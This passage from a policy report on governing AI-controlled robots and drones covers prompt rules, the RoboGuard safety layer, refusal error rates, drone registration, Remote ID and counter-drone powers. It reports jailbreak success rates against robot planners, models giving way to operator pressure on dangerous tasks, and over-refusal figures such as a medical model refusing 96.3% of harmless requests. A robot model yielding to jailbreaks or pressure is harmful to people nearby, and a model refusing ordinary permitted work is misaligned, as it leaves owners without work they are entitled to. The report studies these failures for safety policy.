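The evidence for written rules is weak so far. Nakao and Takemoto gave the 17 least safe models a reminder in their prompts to behave responsibly, and the models' average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. With the reminder, one medical model refused 96.3% of harmless requests, up from 7.0%. Chang and colleagues did somewhat better by reminding models that the people and animals in the images were living beings, which cut the rate of harm from 37.4% to 30.4%. Both reminders were short, so a longer and more careful set of rules might achieve more.

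Results for safety training are mixed. Alt suspects that the closed models did better because their developers' safety training covers more than conversation, but the tests can't confirm that. Among the vision-language-action models, a version of π0.5 that other researchers had trained for safety caused harm in 20.9% of runs, slightly more than the ordinary version.

Checkpoints have the most support. Grover tested a very simple one by asking the same model, before the robot moved, whether it would carry out the instruction in the scene shown by the cameras. The check would have stopped all 15 dangerous instructions and none of 15 harmless ones. Astra could recognize that a knife didn't belong in a toy basket, but the control software never prompted it to check. The 2023 chatbots also judged tasks better when asked whether the tasks were acceptable.

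Grover's test was small, the dangers were obvious from the words, and the check used recorded images instead of live runs. A question asked only at the start would also miss a hazard that appears later, such as a child who walks in halfway through. The models rarely reassess the danger on their own. On the real robot, Sun and colleagues found that only 12 of 214 refusals came after the task had begun.

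Barez (2026), a member of the *Science Robotics* team, puts less trust in models and argues in *AI robots can go rogue* for protection that doesn't depend on the AI being right, such as a physical emergency brake and zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. A working zone would prevent the hot-water injury even if the model had mistaken the hand for a mug. But the zone would also stop a care robot from helping someone out of bed, so makers would need exceptions for some of the most useful jobs.

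### How one safety layer works

Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots*, built and tested a layer called RoboGuard, which sits between the planning model and the robot:

1. Before the robot goes to work, its designer writes rules in ordinary language and lists the actions the robot can take. The tests used three rules: respect privacy, don't physically harm anyone, and avoid hazardous areas.
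2. As the robot moves around, it builds a map of places, objects and people.
3. A second language model reads the rules and the map and writes constraints for this particular place. If the map shows a building site in region 4, the constraint might be "never go to region 4". This model never sees the user's request, so a manipulative request can't influence it directly.
4. An ordinary program translates the robot's plan into the same notation as the constraints and goes through it action by action. If the plan breaks a constraint, the program substitutes a safe one.

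The notation is linear temporal logic, which engineers use for exact statements about what must always, never or eventually happen. Each rule produces one constraint, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, and the plan must satisfy all of them at once:

φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

The researchers prove that the final plan always satisfies the safety constraints, φ_safe, whatever the planning model proposes. The proof doesn't show that these are the right constraints. If the second model fails to identify a danger, the program will enforce an incomplete set.

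The team tested RoboGuard with a planner based on GPT-4o. The harmful behaviours included blocking an emergency exit, secretly watching someone and colliding with a person. Each figure in the table is the share of simulated attempts in which the robot carried out the request.

| Request | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless task | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful, asked directly | 1.3% | 0.2% |
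| Harmful, with a jailbreak prepared in advance | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Harmful, by an attacker with full access to the layer's workings | not tested | 5.2% |

The researchers tried 35 harmful requests on a real wheeled robot. When jailbroken, the robot carried out all of them without the safety layer and none with it. The results are strong, particularly because the layer held up against attackers who could see how it worked.

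Most of the remaining failures came from the judgement of the second model, which in some scenes had to recognise that a hammer could be a weapon as well as a tool. In one set of tests, attacks succeeded 4.3% of the time when the model worked through the rules step by step and 12.8% when it didn't. A newer model would probably do better than GPT-4o. The layer also needs an accurate map and a plan it can read, so it would not work as it stands with a vision-language-action model.

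Keeping the request from the second model also has a drawback. RoboGuard can evaluate what the robot is about to do in a room, but it can't use what the request reveals about why somebody wants it done.

The perfect score on harmless tasks is limited evidence that the layer rarely blocks them, because the test included only ten. A layer that wrongly blocked one harmless task in 20 would still have about a 60% chance of allowing all ten.

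### When harmful requests are rare

Wrongly blocked requests matter because harmful ones are probably a tiny share of the total. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people give a group of robots one million instructions, of which ten are harmful. A check that catches 99% of the harmful instructions and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest would block about ten harmful instructions and about 10,000 harmless ones.

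| | Instructions | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10 | 9.9 | 0.1 |
| Harmless | 999,990 | about 10,000 | about 989,990 |

The check will probably stop all ten harmful instructions, but it will also block about 1,010 harmless instructions for every harmful one. For wrong blocks to be no more common than right ones, it could block only one harmless instruction in 100,000.

If a household gave its robot 20 instructions a day, the robot would wrongly refuse one about every five days. The household would almost certainly never see a correct refusal, and neither it nor the robot's maker would have much evidence that the check was worth the trouble. DJI cited delays to legitimate users as a reason for dropping its blocks. A robot maker that received thousands of complaints for every harm it prevented would face similar pressure to drop the check, and owners would look for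 a way to turn it off.

Real models make more mistakes than the one in the example. Nakao and Takemoto found that their 72 models refused 11.9% of harmless instructions on average, which would be about 119,000 in the million. In Alt's tests, the two GPT models, the safest of the six, left between 19% and 28% of harmless tasks unfinished. The simulated robot caused some of those failures, and often the model had stopped to ask a sensible question about where to pour a liquid. Even so, no model in Alt's tests was both safe and useful when it controlled the arm, since each one either acted unsafely in at least a quarter of the dangerous runs or left at least a fifth of the harmless tasks undone.

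A second check that reviews only the instructions the first one blocked could reduce the number of wrong blocks. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, wrong blocks in the example would fall from 10,000 to about 100, and the two checks together would still catch, on average, 9.8 of the ten harmful instructions. Two language models trained on similar text would probably share some mistakes, though, so the real gain would be smaller.

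A maker could also apply the strict check only to instructions that involve things like knives, medicines, heat or recording people. If those instructions made up 5% of the total and included all ten harmful ones, wrong blocks would fall to about 500. The robot could ask a question instead of refusing, which would take the owner a few seconds to answer. Wrongly blocking a harmless instruction is less serious than missing a harmful one, so some inconvenience is worth accepting, especially where the harm would be severe.

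### Refusal and geofencing compared

Geofencing restricts drones using a list of zones, while a language model judges whether to refuse each order. A list can't cover harms that depend on the situation, but it is predictable. A pilot could look up DJI's zones before setting out, and the drone would apply them the same way every time. A language model is less predictable, and may refuse an order in conversation but carry it out a minute later with a robot arm.

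A person can also persuade a model to do a task it has refused. When a model declined a task in Alt's tests, a scripted operator pressed it up to three times without adding any information about the hazard. Models controlling the robot gave way in 22% of these cases, about twice the rate in chat, and usually after the first reassurance. Claude Fable 5.2 almost never obeyed a dangerous order immediately when it controlled the robot, but it gave way under pressure in 54 of 220 runs, while the GPT models never gave way.

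Alt suggests that makers should decide who may override a refusal, and that an override should require the operator to acknowledge the specific hazard. The acknowledgement would help a careless operator more than it would hinder a malicious one, who already knows about the hazard. Restricting who can override would do more to prevent misuse, but in a private home the person with that permission is normally the owner.

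DJI alone could remove its geofencing zones for everyone, and it did. Who can change a robot's refusals depends on where the model runs. If it runs on the provider's servers, the provider can strengthen or weaken the refusals of every connected robot at once, and the robot's maker can rewrite the rules in the prompt or change providers. If it runs on the owner's hardware, no company can withdraw or improve its refusals, but the owner can replace the model.

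Alt reports, as do Nakao and Takemoto, that the models owners can run themselves refuse least. Nakao and Takemoto point out that a hospital, for example, may have to use one of these less safe models because privacy rules often make it hard to send patients' data to an outside company.

Someone with control of the robot's software may also be able to remove a separate safety layer, even if the planning model can't override it. Fixed limits in the motor controllers are probably harder to remove and much easier to regulate. An inspector can measure how fast an arm moves, just as the EU can set a top speed for the lightest drones. A legal duty to refuse harmful orders would need an agreed test, and different testers' results for GPT-6 Astra this autumn ranged from a place in the safest group to attempted harm in 15 of 15 trials.

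## Registration and remote identification

Registration and remote identification help the authorities find the person responsible for misuse, but they don't stop a machine from doing harm, as location limits and refusals are meant to. They prevent misuse only if owners expect the authorities to look for them.

### What an investigator can learn

Owner registration records a person's name and contact details in a government database under a registration number. The maker assigns each drone its own serial number. Remote ID is a signal a drone broadcasts in flight, giving its identity and position. The FAA compares it to a licence plate.

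| Record | What an investigator can learn | What the investigator needs first |
|---|---|---|
| Owner registration | The name and contact details of whoever registered | A number to look up |
| Serial number | Which machine it is and, if the maker and shop kept records, who bought it | The drone or its signal |
| Remote ID | Where the drone is and where the pilot is standing | A receiver within range during the flight |

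*Brennan v. Dickson* (Pillard, 2022), the court ruling that upheld the American remote identification rule, lists what the signal contains. A new drone must continuously send its serial number, its position, height and speed, the position of the pilot's controller, and the time. Anyone nearby can read this on a phone with the right app. The signal contains no name, and the public cannot look up the owner. Owners of older drones can attach a small module that sends the take-off point instead of the pilot's position, so an officer who goes there may not find the pilot.

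The pilot's position is useful even if nobody registered the drone, because an officer who can see that position on a phone can walk over and ask for the pilot's name.

### The fight over the American register

In December 2015 the FAA ordered owners of drones weighing between 0.55 and 55 pounds (250 grams to 25 kilograms) to register. Registration cost $5, and about 760,000 hobbyists had signed up by the time a court ruled on the requirement in 2017, according to *That Won't Fly*, a summary of the case by the law firm Kelley Drye. Anyone who failed to register risked up to three years in prison, as Iowa State's Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation explains.

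John Taylor, a hobbyist from the Washington area, challenged the FAA's registration order in court. His main argument was that Congress had barred the FAA in 2012 from making rules for model aircraft that hobbyists flew under certain safety conditions, and that the order was such a rule. In May 2017, in *Taylor v. Huerta*, a federal appeals court agreed and struck down the rule for those hobbyists.

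In December 2017 Congress restored the registration requirement for hobbyists' drones, which a court had struck down earlier that year. Garland (2018), ruling against Taylor in a later case, *Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*, points out that the 2017 decision had never covered hobbyists who flew outside the safety conditions of their exemption. Congress sharply narrowed that exemption in 2018. By May 2022, 865,505 drones were registered, 538,172 of them recreational.

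### The Remote ID rule and the Brennan case

In 2016 Congress told the FAA to develop a way to identify drones from a distance, now called Remote ID. The agency published a proposal at the end of 2019, received about 53,000 comments and issued the final rule in January 2021. Manufacturers had to build Remote ID into new drones from September 2022, and pilots had to use it from September 2023. The FAA then delayed enforcement for six months because add-on modules were scarce and it had a backlog of applications for sites where drones may fly without Remote ID. When that period ended, nearly eight years after Congress's request, the FAA (2024) warned that pilots who did not comply could face fines or lose their certificates.

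The FAA originally wanted drones to also send their data over the internet to companies that would store it. It dropped the plan after public objections and technical difficulties, leaving only a local radio signal. If no receiver is nearby during the flight, nobody has a record of it.

Tyler Brennan, an Air Force pilot who also owns a drone shop, argued that even the local signal amounted to constant surveillance without a warrant, in breach of the Fourth Amendment, the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. In July 2022 the same appeals court rejected his argument, reasoning that drones fly in the open, where people can see them, and that the average hobbyist flies for about 94 minutes a month, which reveals little about anybody's life. The FAA also had no plans to store the broadcasts, and the rule let it match a serial number to an owner only for aviation safety and security. The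 court left pilots free to challenge particular uses of the data.

### Europe and Britain

The EU registers the operator, and one number covers every ordinary drone that operator flies. Operators must register if their drone weighs 250 grams or more, or if it has a camera and is not a toy. Since January 2024, most new drones above the lightest class have had to broadcast the operator's number along with their position. An officer who reads the signal in the EU therefore gets a number assigned to a person or company, while the number in an American signal is assigned to the drone. The EU's draft amendments of June 2026 would extend the scheme to nearly every camera drone.

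Britain's Civil Aviation Authority began requiring Remote ID later, on 1 January 2026, for most new drones with a British class label. Older drones that weigh 100 grams or more and have a camera have until January 2028 to comply, so it is too early to judge the programme.

### How many owners comply

*Small Unmanned Aircraft System (sUAS) Traffic Analysis (A11L.UAS.91)* (Wallace, Rice, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives the best American figures, which come from the FAA. In April 2025, a year after enforcement began, 50% of the 415,095 commercial registrations and 31% of the 456,169 recreational ones listed Remote ID equipment, or about 40% overall.

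These percentages come from registration records, so they can understate or overstate compliance. Some owners probably have Remote ID but never updated their registration, and some fly only at the approved sites. But the records omit unregistered drones, whose owners are the least likely to comply.

Professional operators also make registration mistakes. In December 2025 the aviation law firm Rupprecht Law checked 7,459 registered drones from the four makers it deals with most, and about 62% appeared not to comply. Only 18 of those had the number of an add-on module on their registration. The firm thinks many operators assume the manufacturer has handled compliance and register the number on the airframe instead of a Remote ID number. The sample covers only part of the register and four makers, so the percentage is weak evidence about drones in general. But police find no match whether the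 owner misunderstood the form or was dishonest.

Broadcasting an identity also doesn't make pilots obey other rules. Wallace and colleagues collected drones' identification signals near airports in Indiana and Florida, and 6,037 of the recorded flights included altitude data. About 22% of these went above 400 feet, the usual legal ceiling, and 13% reached 500 feet or more. The height estimates are rough, and some pilots may have had permission or been flying around a tall building. The pilots may not have known their drones were broadcasting, or may have correctly assumed that no officer was monitoring the signals.

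### Whether the police can use the signal

*Drones* (2024), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, found that the local police forces it contacted knew little about Remote ID and said the FAA had given them no guidance on using it. To turn a serial number into a name, an officer had to ask one of the FAA's 25 liaison agents, who covered the whole country and helped with drug-smuggling cases. The agents typically replied within 48 hours, while the flights that Wallace and colleagues recorded typically lasted less than 35 minutes. All seven law enforcement agencies that discussed the delay with the auditors said it would significantly slow their response.

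Access to drone registration data has improved. By January 2026 the FAA had built a tool that lets authorised users look up a drone's registration directly, and in March it showed police at a conference how to use Remote ID data. But GAO reports that the Justice Department opted out of the tool and has no direct access to the FAA's drone data. The department includes the FBI, which investigates many of the most serious drone incidents. The Department of Homeland Security planned to finish its own app for police by August 2025, but GAO still lists that work as incomplete.

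The receivers' limited range is another problem. Pierce Aerospace, which supplied them for the traffic study, estimates that they detect a drone from about three nautical miles away in towns and seven in the countryside. Wallace and colleagues note that nobody has joined the receivers into one network. A receiver that is close enough can still produce a very good record. Those used by Wallace and colleagues captured the path of a drone that hit the Salesforce Tower in Indianapolis.

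### What the prosecutions relied on

The Justice Department has publicised a series of cases against people who flew drones over big sports events. In five of them, from January 2024 to the 2026 World Cup, the pilot or the prosecutors said the drone was unregistered. Investigators therefore could not have identified the owner from the register.

The Justice Department describes cases in which the authorities found pilots in other ways. At an American football game in Baltimore, state troopers followed the drone to its landing place and found the pilot there. In another case, the pilot had left before the authorities arrived, but they traced him to his home. During the World Cup, the FBI intercepted an unregistered DJI drone near the Dallas stadium in a counter-drone operation, according to the department. The registration requirement still gave the authorities something to use against pilots.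 For example, the complaint over a flight at a California stadium in November 2025 includes the failure to register, the department reports.

Prosecutors chose to publicise these cases. A registered pilot who made an honest mistake may have got a phone call or a fine instead, so nobody can tell from these cases how often the register helps.

The identification system has also failed visibly. On 29 October 2026 a drone disrupted flights at Reagan National Airport in Washington. According to *FBI seeking suspects accused of flying drone near DCA* (Egitto, 2026), the FBI was still looking nearly three weeks later for people whom witnesses had reportedly seen flying it at a marina. If anyone had recorded a Remote ID signal that led to a registered owner, the bureau would have had little need to ask the public for help. The authorities also never identified who flew drones over American military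 bases in 2024.

The FAA has penalised few drone pilots. It lists fines of between $1,771 and $36,770 for 18 flights that took place between 2023 and 2025, and action against the licences of eight pilots in 2025. In 2019 it was already receiving more than 2,000 reports of unauthorised flights a year. A 2026 order makes legal action the agency's default response, according to Autonomy Global's *Hammer and Nails*, and the maximum fine is $75,000 per violation.

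### Careless owners and determined attackers

Registration works best on people who break the rules without meaning harm, and there are many of them. American authorities seized more than 500 drones in the first three weeks of the World Cup, according to Scripps News' *Drone crackdown* (2026), and one of the men charged had been trying to film a church in Houston. Ryan's *Drone Pilot Pleads Guilty To Flying Near Charlotte Airport* (2026) reports that a pilot pleaded guilty in September 2026 over a flight that began in a public viewing park between two active runways at Charlotte's airport. The pilot was probably not planning an attack, given how conspicuous the spot was. Registration at least gives such people an occasion to learn the rules and gives the authorities an address for contacting them.

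Some people know the rule and fly anyway, without intending an attack. The man who flew a drone over baseball's All-Star Game in Atlanta had seen a warning on his controller. He got six months' probation and a $500 fine, according to the Justice Department. Identification should have its largest effect on people like him, who want a good view and would rather not be caught, but only if they think they are likely to be caught.

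Determined attackers have no reason to register their drones, and neither do armed groups in war zones. In the Western plots that van 't Land collected, the authorities stopped attacks because security services already knew the people involved. An attacker who expects to die or be arrested may not care about being identified.

The better argument that Remote ID helps against attackers relies on other pilots complying. Justice Department officials told GAO that the signal may help the FBI separate registered drones with a known operator from unregistered ones that may have a criminal purpose. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1,000 drones fly near major events and one of them is hostile and silent. If 60% of the harmless drones are silent too, about 600 look as suspicious as the hostile one. At 5% there are about 50, and at 1% about ten. Getting careless owners to comply therefore makes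 a determined attacker easier to spot, but the signal helps little until almost everybody complies. The United States was far from that in 2025, with Remote ID on 40% of registrations, although the share of drones in the air with it was probably higher because new ones have it built in.

### The objections

Brennan accepted that Remote ID for hobbyists was "very much appropriate when tied to legitimate safety and security concerns", but he worried about what else the government would do with it. That worry has proved fairly well founded. The court relied partly on the FAA being able to share owners' details only for its own enforcement, and said that wider police access would need a formal change of policy. The FAA made that change a year later, and since September 2023 it has been able to share registration data with agencies investigating violations of any law they are responsible for enforcing.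 The change is reasonable if the aim is to catch criminals, but it allows wider sharing than the judges described.

Because the FAA does not store remote identification broadcasts, it can't track a hobbyist's movements over months, but police also can't look up who flew over a power station the week before. A network that stored the broadcasts would help police more but intrude further on privacy, and no technical improvement would remove that tradeoff.

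Pilots also dislike that strangers can see where they are standing, but the same feature can help someone a pilot is harassing. When someone used a drone to stalk the woman in Rockingham County, Virginia, nothing happened at first, according to Police1. A signal she could read herself would at least have given her the pilot's position to report.

The $5 registration fee is a small burden, though an add-on Remote ID module costs more. A stronger objection is that honest owners comply and criminals don't. Defenders reply that the same is true of car number plates, which are still worth having. But plates are easier to enforce, because police can pull over a car without them, while a drone without Remote ID may be gone before anyone notices that its signal is missing.

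### A number on the robot's back

Before Remote ID existed, American drones had to carry a registration number on the outside. The number was almost useless because nobody could read it while the drone was flying. It would work on a robot walking down a street, since the people the robot bothers are usually close enough to read it.

Some places already require delivery robots to carry identification. Virginia's 2017 law requires a visible plate with the owner's name and contact details and a unique number. A humanoid could carry the same plate, which needs no radio signal or app. A plate would have added little in Cologne, where the suspects were walking beside their R1. It would help more when a robot is out alone or abandoned.

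A wider registration scheme needs a law first. The FAA had more than half a century of authority over aircraft and still lost in *Taylor v. Huerta*, and most countries have no equivalent agency for walking robots. In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider an EU register of advanced robots and which kinds it should cover, but no such register followed. China issued standards for humanoid robots in March 2026. A standard can set how makers number their robots, but tracing misuse also requires a list of who owns them. The GUARD Act, now before the US House, concerns security reviews, not registration.

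The Parliament's question of which kinds to register is harder to answer for robots than for drones. Regulators could set a 250-gram threshold for drones because a drone's weight roughly indicates how much damage it does if it falls. Weight would be a poor guide for robots, since a light one with a good camera may be the worst for privacy. A better test is whether the robot goes out among strangers. This test follows the American Remote ID rule, which exempts indoor flights.

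### Robots that never go out

The reasons that persuaded the court in *Brennan v. Dickson* become arguments against identification when a robot is inside a home. A home robot works where people most expect privacy. It may be on all day, compared with a hobby drone's 94 minutes a month, and anyone outside could use its signal to learn which houses contain an expensive machine.

Registration would also do little for someone whose partner is watching her through the household robot. She usually knows whose robot it is, and the partner may well be the registered owner, but it is hard to prove what he did with it.

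Registration could do more against takeover. When researchers find a flaw that lets outsiders control a robot, somebody has to reach the owners and get them to install the fix, and registration records would show whom to contact. Car makers use ownership records for recalls in the same way. The objection that determined attackers won't register doesn't apply here, because the owners are the ones at risk and have a reason to register. Unitree promised in 2025 to send out fixes, and those would reach more robots if the company knew how to contact every owner, including second-hand buyers.

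### Whether account records could do the same job

Investigators already trace drone pilots through online accounts. In one case, the FBI and the Naval Criminal Investigative Service investigated a YouTube channel showing what appeared to be drone footage of national defence facilities, including the Raven Rock military complex. The FBI compared the internet addresses linked to several email accounts and checked a recovery phone number, according to the Justice Department. The pilot who flew over the Baltimore game had a DJI account.

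Remote ID can show where a drone's pilot is, but not what he is trying to do. A robot with a hosted language model would leave a fuller record, because the robot's maker can connect a serial number to a customer's account and the model provider receives the requests. The provider's customer is often the maker, so the provider may not know the owner's name. The police would then need records from both companies, which together could show who asked for what and when.

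Like registration, account records will mostly catch people who aren't trying to hide. The records have gaps, several of them where misuse is most likely. They don't cover handheld controllers or models that run on the robot itself, and neither do a hosted model's refusals. A family may share one account. If an intruder has taken over an account, the requests will appear under the victim's name, and the login records may be the only evidence of the intrusion. Police in one country may also wait a long time for records from a company in another.

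They are also the worst for privacy, because they store what people say at home. One way to reduce this problem is to keep the log inside the robot. In 2017 the British researchers Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed an "ethical black box" for robots, modelled on an aeroplane's flight recorder. The EU's new machinery regulation, which applies from January 2027, takes a small step in that direction. It requires records of the decisions made by safety software to be kept for a year, but only so that inspectors can check that the machine meets the rules.

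A recorder in the robot would not help if the owner erased it, and a domestic abuser would have time to do that. But the police in Cologne seized the R1 soon after the incident, and a log of its last few hours of commands would probably have shown them whether anyone was steering it live.

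## Powers to detect and stop a machine in use

Registration may help the police find a pilot after a flight, but it doesn't stop a drone that is over a runway now. Somebody has to notice the drone, decide whether it is a threat, and bring it down or make it leave. When consumer drones became common, most police forces and airports could not do this, partly because they lacked the equipment and partly because the law did not allow it.

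### Why the law got in the way

Counter-drone work has three parts. Detection means noticing a drone, usually with radar, radio sensors or cameras. Identification means working out what the drone is doing and who is flying it, which is easier if the drone is broadcasting Remote ID. Stopping the drone, which American law calls mitigation, includes disrupting its radio link, taking control of it, catching it and destroying it.

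Almost all the methods of detecting or stopping a drone could break laws that were not written for drones. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Law Enforcement Actions* (2026) lists the American ones. Intercepting the signals between a drone and its pilot may count as wiretapping. Jamming can break the laws that protect radio and satellite links, and taking control of the drone can break the law against computer hacking. Shooting it down may be a crime because a drone is legally an aircraft.

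Lawmakers couldn't simply repeal these laws, because the protections are still needed. For example, an officer who jams a drone may also jam an ambulance crew's radios.

### The Gatwick closure

Reports of drones near the runway closed London's Gatwick Airport for 30 hours over three days just before Christmas 2018, disrupting 1,000 flights and more than 140,000 passengers. The police eventually called in the Army, according to Guernsey Press' *What happened during the Gatwick Airport drone incident?* (2021).

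Thompson (2019) reported in *Gatwick drone inquiry has ‘no lines of inquiry’ left to pursue* that the local force, Sussex Police, counted 129 drone sightings, 109 of them from witnesses it considered credible, such as a pilot, airport workers and airport police. The sightings came in 12 clusters, each lasting between seven and 45 minutes. In six of the clusters, witnesses clearly saw two drones at once. The police concluded that at least two drones had flown and that whoever flew them knew the airport well. They ruled out 96 people, but by September 2019 the operation had cost £790,000 and they had no realistic leads.

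The evidence for the drones is therefore mainly eyewitness reports. The police had arrested a man and a woman but soon released them without charge (DW, 2018, *British police release Gatwick drone suspects*). They also ruled out two damaged drones found nearby, and the chief constable admitted that some of the sightings might have been of police drones (Creedy, 2018, *Damaged drones ruled out of Gatwick inquiry*). It is unlikely that so many trained witnesses were all wrong, but nobody could check their reports at the time.

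Even if every cluster had lasted the full 45 minutes, people would have seen drones for only nine of the 30 hours. For much of the rest, the airport probably stayed closed because nobody could be sure the drones had gone. Better detection might have saved more flights than a better way of bringing drones down.

### Britain's new police powers

In autumn 2018, before the Gatwick closure, the British government asked the public whether police should be able to stop and search people over drone offences. Many respondents thought the power would be out of proportion to the threat. In February 2019 the government promised it anyway, citing the closure.

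The resulting Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act became law in April 2021. The UK Government's *Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) confirm that until then a constable had no power to order a pilot to land a drone in such cases. The act created that power and others to stop and search, to enter premises with a warrant and to issue fixed penalties. It also allowed the authorities to use counter-drone technology to prevent certain offences around airports and prisons.

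Most of these powers are useful only once the police have a suspect. An officer can't order a pilot to land a drone without finding the pilot, and nobody found the pilot at Gatwick. The act probably helps more with ordinary offenders than it would have helped at Gatwick, the case that inspired it. Police Professional's *Police could gain new powers to tackle unlawful use of drones* (2021) reports that airports also spent millions of pounds on equipment, and this dealt more directly with what had gone wrong.

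### Military bases and European airports

The authorities have also had trouble with drones over American military bases. Drones repeatedly entered restricted airspace over Langley Air Force Base in Virginia in 2023, the Lowy Institute reports, and investigators could not explain intrusions at other bases in 2024 after weeks of work.

The airports that stopped flights across Europe in 2025 faced the same dilemma as Gatwick. Keeping the runway open risks a collision, but closing it lets anyone with a drone, or with a convincing report of one, shut an airport.

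In Britain, reported drone incidents near military sites rose from 126 in 2024 to 266 in 2025, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *New powers for Defence personnel to defeat drones*, though some of the increase may come from staff watching more carefully. British law gave counter-drone powers to the police, prisons and a few other bodies, but not to the military staff guarding those sites. The government's Armed Forces Bill would extend the powers to them. An expert told Forces News in *Armed Forces get more powers to down rogue drones* that the change was unlikely to make much difference in the short term. In late November 2026 the two Houses of Parliament were still exchanging amendments to the bill.

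Other countries are making similar changes. The Lowy Institute describes German plans to let the armed forces bring down drones over domestic critical infrastructure and to give the police counter-drone tools. Australia is buying counter-drone systems for its military, some for domestic sites, and is considering counter-drone powers for the police. Its communications regulator bans jammers except under narrow exemptions.

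### The Safer Skies Act

The United States gave its justice and homeland security departments counter-drone powers in 2018, but they could protect very few places. According to *Playbook or Rental?* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, stadiums and other venues have since asked the departments for help 121,000 times and received it 77 times. Until December 2025, no state or local officer could legally bring down a drone.

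The Safer Skies Act changed that, subject to conditions the two departments set out in July 2026. The Congressional Research Service describes the main ones.

| | To detect and track a drone | To stop a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Online course and test | Two weeks at an FBI centre in Alabama, less for prison staff |
| Equipment | Approved types only | Approved types only |
| Before acting | A signed plan | A signed plan, advance notice to the FBI centre and a credible threat |
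| During | Limits on collecting and sharing data | A proportionate response, with notice to the FAA within five minutes of switching the system on |
| Afterwards | A report every six months | The same, plus a report within 48 hours |

Officers may not use either power solely to interfere with free speech or other First Amendment rights. The local powers also expire at the end of 2031 (FCC, 2026).

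These conditions are sensible, but they slow the spread of these powers. By 1 July 2026 the FBI centre had trained 61 officers from 46 agencies, in a country with roughly 18,000 police agencies.

### The 2026 World Cup

The first large test, the World Cup, began in June before the rules were ready. By then, about 60 local officers in the 11 American host cities were working as temporary federal officers under FBI supervision. The federal government had given the host states $250 million for equipment, and the FAA closed the airspace over stadiums, fan festivals, hotels and training sites.

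By the end, the authorities had seized more than 700 drones, according to the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Celebrates Successful Counter-Drone Efforts* (2026). The FBI had detected almost 1,600, according to a report quoted in the House Homeland Security Committee's *The Road to Victory* (2026).

FBI director Kash Patel said that the bureau and its partners "took down over 700 drones". ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026) reported that officers took some of the drones from people's hands, so dividing 700 by 1,600 doesn't give the share of flights that the authorities stopped. In Kansas City, where police had sensors and jammers, the FBI counted 22 drones detected and 16 seized in the first week or so (Small Wars Journal's *Counter-UAS Operations at the World Cup* (2026)).

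CSIS found that most of the people whose drones the FBI had seized by early July were hobbyists who wanted pictures, and very few were malicious. The tournament therefore showed that the authorities can catch careless pilots at a few heavily guarded places after months of preparation. It gave much less evidence of how they would do against a determined attacker. That danger was real, since in June prosecutors charged five men with plotting to fly drones carrying explosives over a sports event at the White House.

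### The limits of counter-drone systems

A country has far more possible targets than it can guard. The Lowy Institute points out that these include ordinary public places as well as airports and bases. Each counter-drone system covers a small area and needs constant attention. No single kind of sensor reliably finds every drone, so a well-protected site needs several systems, and somebody must pay for and maintain them all. The federal money for the World Cup equipment does not cover upkeep after September 2028.

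Disabling a drone over a crowd is dangerous because it could fall on people. According to CSIS, officials at the World Cup had about 90 seconds to decide what to do after detecting a drone, and they preferred to catch drones or take control of them for this reason.

Jamming can also interrupt other people's communications, including another agency's emergency radio. The Department of Homeland Security warned before the tournament that uncoordinated counter-drone systems could interfere with one another.

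In August 2026 CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade association, challenged the orders that let local police use such equipment. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) explains that CTIA wanted a monitored pilot programme first and argued that Congress had never exempted local police from the ban on jamming. CTIA has an obvious interest because its members run mobile networks, but jamming could also stop people in a stadium from calling an ambulance.

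Attackers also adapt. Both sides in Ukraine have repeatedly changed their drones in response to each other's defences, so equipment that worked in 2026 may not work for long.

No counter-drone system stopped any of the recorded Western plots, which is consistent with these limits. The systems are most useful at places such as airports, prisons and stadiums, where nuisance flights are common and security staff are already on duty.

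### Stopping a robot on the street

Walking robots are much easier to stop than drones. In the 90 seconds that World Cup officials had, a drone flying at 19 metres a second, the EU's limit for the lightest class, covers about 1.7 kilometres. A robot moving at a brisk human walk covers about 135 metres. Officers can surround it without worrying about a crowd underneath, although grabbing a machine with powerful moving joints could injure them. In Cologne, the police took the R1 out of a car boot.

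Police also need fewer new powers to stop a ground robot than to stop a drone. The American law against destroying aircraft does not cover a robot dog, and police can usually seize an object used in a crime. But the laws on jamming and hacking would probably still apply, and the Safer Skies Act covers only unmanned aircraft, so it would not authorize an American officer to cut a robot's radio link. This matters little as long as officers can physically reach the robot.

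The UK Parliament's *Armed Forces Bill* (2026), as introduced, goes further by covering any device that works autonomously or by remote control with nobody on board, including humanoids and robot lawnmowers. Military staff could interfere with such a device or seize it, but only to deal with listed offences, such as sabotage, that concern defence sites or property. These powers would not cover a robot harassing someone in the street away from those sites.

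### Robots that are already inside

Counter-drone systems detect machines coming from outside, but a household robot is already in the living room and a hospital robot is allowed on the ward. These robots are easy to detect, but their misuse may look like normal work.

Whoever is next to an indoor robot is usually best placed to stop it. Factory machines have long had emergency stops for this reason. The international standard for these stops, ISO 13850, describes a function that a single human action triggers. The EU's new machinery regulation requires an emergency stop on most machines, with exceptions where it would not reduce the risk. The EU's AI Act also requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, though many home robots may not count as high-risk.

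A stop button is harder to design for a humanoid than for a factory arm. The arm's brakes can hold it in place when the power goes off, but a two-legged robot that loses power falls over, perhaps onto the person who pressed the button. It may need to crouch or put down what it is carrying before it switches off. A robot helping a patient out of bed should not let go of the patient when the button is pressed. Makers therefore have to decide, for each job, what the robot should do when someone presses stop.

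Anyone within reach should be able to use the stop button, including visitors and patients. Pranksters will sometimes press it, but that does little harm compared with leaving a frightened person unable to stop the machine. The button won't help someone who doesn't know that her partner is watching her through the robot, or who fears what he will do if she switches it off.

### Remote shutdown

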